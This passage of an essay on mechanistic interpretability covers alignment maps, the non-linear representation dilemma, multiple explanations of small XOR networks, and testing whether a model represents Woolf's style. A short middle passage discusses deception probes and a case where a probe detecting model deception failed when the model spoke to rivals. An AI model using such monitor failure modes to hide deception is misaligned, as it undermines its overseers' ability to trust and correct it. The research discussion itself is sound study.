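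An algorithm's variables rarely correspond to individual neurons in a language model. Researchers apply a reversible function, called an alignment map, to the activations, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and convert the result back into activations. In the most common method, distributed alignment search, the map is in effect a rotation, and training adjusts it so that the model's outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible.

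An algorithm that passed these tests on a wide range of inputs would come close to what we have called an explanation. But the choice of map raises a problem familiar from philosophy of mind. On an early theory, a physical system performs a computation if we can map its states onto the computation's states. Critics argued that this was trivial, because with a contrived enough map, almost any system would count as performing almost any computation. Requiring the right response to interventions excludes many contrived maps, but it is unclear whether it excludes enough.

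### Any algorithm, given a flexible map

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that it doesn't. If there is no limit on the alignment map, they can match any algorithm for a task to any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
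- At every layer, there is some activation that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second condition matters most. If every input has its own activation, the activation identifies the input. A complicated enough map can then act as a lookup table that identifies the inputs involved in a swap and selects an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. Because such a map carries out the algorithm itself, we can't learn anything from perfect agreement about how the network solves the task.

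Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. They gave Pythia language models sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm had one inner variable, for whether the repeated name was the first or the second. With a flexible map, swaps in networks with *random weights* agreed perfectly with the algorithm, even though these networks can't do the task and so don't meet the theorem's last condition.

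In practice, even a flexible map can fail. On a task like Geiger and colleagues' circuit, the swaps for one of three algorithms agreed only about half the time. Sutter and colleagues think the map was too small.

Allowing only linear maps is a natural response, but it assumes that the network represents the variables linearly, which may be part of what the experiment was meant to find out. In the language model with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of a linear map rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, as one would hope. But linear maps were also sometimes more accurate than the network, so they may do some of the task themselves. Hewitt and Liang met the same difficulty with probes.

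A better response is to test the map on different kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its accuracy was low, just as a lookup table for Juana and Kristi would fail on new names. They call their theorem a form of extreme overfitting and conclude that generalisation should play a crucial role in this kind of analysis. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that generalisation and prediction are the best setting for these questions.

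But an ordinary held-out test won't catch the problem, because the flexible maps worked well on new sentences with familiar names. In a study of style, the equivalent would be to fit the map on some of an author's books and test it on others, preferably about different subjects.

### Several explanations of one small network

Limiting the map doesn't guarantee a single explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. Several algorithms build XOR from simpler steps. One checks whether A or B is 1 and then excludes the case where both are. Another checks for A without B and for B without A, and accepts either.

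The network was small enough to search almost exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues first looked for parts of it that could do the task alone, and found 85 that never made a mistake. They could interpret the neurons in each part as logical steps in an average of 536 consistent ways, which makes about 45,500 explanations. They then started with two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that passed every interchange intervention. Both algorithms had matches, 159 in total.

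The problem grew with network size. The median number of explanations from the first approach rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match for an algorithm.

These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different neurons, and a network may well contain several copies of an algorithm. XOR also has only four distinct inputs, apart from some random noise, so two explanations have few chances to make different predictions. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer explanations, although the number did not fall significantly further after four tasks. But two different algorithms did pass the same strict test in one network, so some disagreement would remain however the explanations were counted.

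It is also unclear how far the result extends to language models. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They accept that large language models are very different, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in those models should show why.

They consider several ways to choose among competing explanations. In their experiments, choosing the simplest still left more than one, and it seems arbitrary to reject a quite different explanation because it needs one more neuron. A stricter test could require an explanation to account for the whole network, including why the parts it leaves out don't matter. Researchers could also require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test.

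Researchers could instead accept more than one explanation. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues interpret the dispute between Makelov's and Wu's groups about dormant pathways this way. A direction that activates such a pathway can be good enough for prediction and control, even if it misdescribes the mechanism.

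### Practical use or full reverse engineering

On the pragmatic view, we understand a representation to the extent that our account of it lets us detect or change something better than simpler methods do. The comparison is essential because almost any method works somewhat. Dictionary features, for example, looked much less useful once researchers compared them with well-made probes.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had already given sparse autoencoders a lower priority, announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from full reverse engineering and towards problems with measurable results. One argument for this is that researchers can find a plausible interpretation for almost any direction, but they can also test whether a method catches more deception than a plain probe does, and that result doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the interpretation. Kumar's 2026 work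 fits this view because it made deception probes more reliable without explaining how the models compute deception.

The objection is that a method can work for reasons nobody understands and then stop working. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, two probes worked perfectly when the model talked to allies, but one of them failed when the model talked to rivals. The results with allies gave no sign of this, but someone who knew whether each probe was detecting the truth or the model's answer could have predicted it.

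This is a large part of the case for full reverse engineering, which tries to explain a network by matching its parts to the steps of an algorithm that people can follow. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended this aim in the same month as the DeepMind announcement. Supporters hope a complete explanation would let us predict where a method will fail and find problems that nobody had thought to test for. But no one has such an explanation of a large model.

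The participants in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* agreed that reverse engineering was not yet useful for much outside the field, but disagreed about how much of a model's behavior an explanation had to account for. They measured how much an explanation accounted for by replacing a component with a program that follows the explanation. Suppose a model's average prediction error, or loss, is 3.00 normally, 3.20 when the component always gives its average output, and 3.10 when the program replaces it. The explanation then recovers (3.20 − 3.10) / (3.20 − 3.00) = 50% of the loss.

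One participant's best example was an attention head in GPT-2 that makes the model less likely to repeat certain earlier words. An explanation of this head recovered 77% of the loss, and a more specific version recovered 30–40%. Another participant wanted an explanation of a large model to recover about 99%. By their rough calculation, an explanation that recovered less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would predict text no better than GPT-3.5. An explanation could therefore reach 90% and still leave out everything that makes GPT-4 better. The reply was that the difference between the two models may lie in a few crucial places, which researchers could study directly.

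The same is true of style. Predicting the next word of *Mrs Dalloway* mostly requires spelling, grammar and common phrases. An explanation could therefore recover nearly all the loss on the novel without including anything particular to Woolf.

One proposal in the debate would serve both aims. Researchers would derive an explanation from a large model, build it into a small one, and test whether the small model gets 80% of the way to the large one's performance on a chosen task. If they had correctly explained how a large model imitates Woolf, building that explanation into a small model should help it imitate her too.

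### Concepts or fragments

A more radical doubt is whether networks contain abstract concepts at all. Sceptics argue that a model encounters a concept like kingship only in scattered pieces of text, such as a coronation in one place and a tax in another. Training on each piece makes a small change to the model that is tied to that piece's context, and nothing forces these changes to collect in one place. On this view, the model can write sensibly about kings because many of these changes work together, even though it has no single representation of kingship.

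Those who argue that language models understand concepts usually point to the abstract features that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that such features amount to a basic kind of understanding, below a grasp of facts or principles. On their account, a feature works like a concept if it brings together different appearances of one thing. For example, the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responds even to "the coloured bridge in SF", which doesn't name the bridge. Another feature responds to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes, which suggests a concept of transport links.

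Beckmann and Queloz also require the feature to be specific and to affect the output. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is most active only when that bridge is present, so it is specific to that bridge rather than to bridges or landmarks in general. When Anthropic amplified the feature, the model answered "The Golden Gate Bridge itself" to a question about the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

Training may produce such features because one shared feature is more useful than several incomplete copies when many later steps depend on whether a passage is about kings. The McDonald's answer, however, is evidence that a feature can control the model's output, not that the model normally uses it. Other evidence suggests that models also represent concepts in fragments. The "living room" feature that Kantamneni and colleagues tested was mostly inactive on the French phrase, and dictionaries often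 split a concept into narrower ones. Beckmann and Queloz stress that models run several mechanisms in parallel, which makes their understanding radically unlike ours. Models probably contain both abstract features and many context-bound ones, so a researcher has to find out which kind a given concept has.

The sceptic can answer that these features represent words and texts about kings or bridges, not the things themselves. This objection is weak for literary style, which is a property of texts. The worry about fragments is more serious here, because an author's style could easily be a set of separate habits that the model never combines into one representation.

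### A direction between Woolf and Eliot

A researcher might find a direction in a language model that separates Woolf's prose from Eliot's and identifies the author of 95% of excerpts from novels not used to fit it. Adding the direction to the activations might also make the model's prose more like Woolf's, as rated by a style classifier. The direction would then be readable and give some control, but this evidence would not be enough to meet any of the four standards.

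By Harding's criteria, the researcher still has to show that the model uses the direction for some task, such as continuing a passage by Woolf. Removing the information should make the continuation less like her without changing its subject, names, fluency or period of language. Keeping the period the same is harder because Woolf wrote about half a century after Eliot, so their novels differ in period as well as author. The researcher would need other writers, such as Arnold Bennett, who published in Woolf's time but wrote more traditionally.

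A researcher can't test for misrepresentation without first deciding what the direction is supposed to represent. Suppose it places a page of Woolf's *Night and Day*, one of her more conventional novels, on Eliot's side. This is an error if the direction represents authorship, but it may be correct if the direction represents a manner of narrating.

The verbal descriptions "Woolf's style", "English prose after 1910" and "narration from inside a character's mind" might all predict the direction's activity on the two authors' novels equally well, but they make different predictions about Bennett's novels, Woolf's essays, and a new story that imitates Eliot. A good description would also predict *how* active the direction is on a page where Woolf's narrator moves in and out of a character's thoughts.

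Causal abstraction would require an algorithm, and one direction gives us only one variable. "Identify the author, then write like that author" is a simple algorithm, but it doesn't explain what writing like that author involves. A more useful one might have a variable for how closely the narration follows a character's thoughts and another for how the sentences are built. If we copied only the narration value from a page of Woolf into a page of Eliot, the next sentence should give a thought without "she thought", but keep Eliot's syntax. If the sentence lost Eliot's syntax too, the two variables would not be separate in the model, even if critics distinguish them. The swap should also work on novels we didn't use to find the variables.

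A pragmatist would ask what the direction is good for. Both women wrote unsigned reviews, and the direction might help attribute them if it did this better than Burrows's Delta. It might also help a model imitate Woolf if it worked better than simply prompting for a passage in her manner. But the direction could outperform both methods even if it mostly tracked the period of the language, so practical success would not show that it met the other standards.

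### Whether a critic would pass

We readily credit human critics with understanding an author's style without asking them to pass tests like these, but a scholar who has read Woolf for thirty years would probably do well on some of them. She can describe a habit well enough for another reader to find it on a page that neither of them has seen. Her mistakes can also be informative, as when she takes a clever imitation for Woolf because it shares a trait she relies on.

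A critic might do worse on the comparison with simpler methods. Historians who knew Hamilton's and Madison's writing well could not settle who wrote the disputed *Federalist* essays until Mosteller and Wallace counted small words. But this tested attribution, and a critic may understand much about Woolf's prose that doesn't help attribute it.

Literary critics would also fail a test of understanding that required a unique explanation. One critic can read "One did leave keys on sills" as the narrator's remark and another as Owen's excuse, and each can give a consistent account of the passage. We don't usually conclude that neither understands it. This gives some support to the view that a network can have several acceptable explanations, at least if each makes predictions that could turn out wrong.

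We can't apply causal abstraction to a critic, because we can't swap one variable in her brain and leave the others alone. We can only change the text and ask her again, as Hicke and Mimno did with their models when they removed the punctuation. Her report of how she recognises Woolf may be mistaken, and we have no direct way to check it. In this respect, researchers could learn more about how a network recognises Woolf than anyone knows about how a critic does.

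But a critic's knowledge is mainly about Woolf's prose, not about the critic's own brain. Researchers who study a network need to understand both the prose and the network, because they have to decide which variables to look for before they can swap them. Word length and semicolon use are easy to specify, and the perspective of a single sentence can be specified with more effort. Critics have described how Woolf organises a whole chapter, but they have no agreed list of variables for it, so a researcher would have to propose some before testing whether a model contains them.
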